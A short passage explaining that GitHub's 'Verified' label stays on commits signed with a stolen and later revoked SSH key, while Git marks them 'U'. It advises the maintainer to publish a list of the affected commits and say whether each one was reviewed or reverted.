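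GitHub keeps the "Verified" label on the thief's commits even after Dana revokes the key, so the label doesn't distinguish them from legitimate ones. Once the maintainer removes an SSH key from the project's list, Git marks commits signed with it `U`, for a valid signature from an unknown key. Anyone browsing the history on GitHub will still see only the green label, so the maintainer should publish a list of the affected commits and say for each one whether somebody has reviewed or reverted it.
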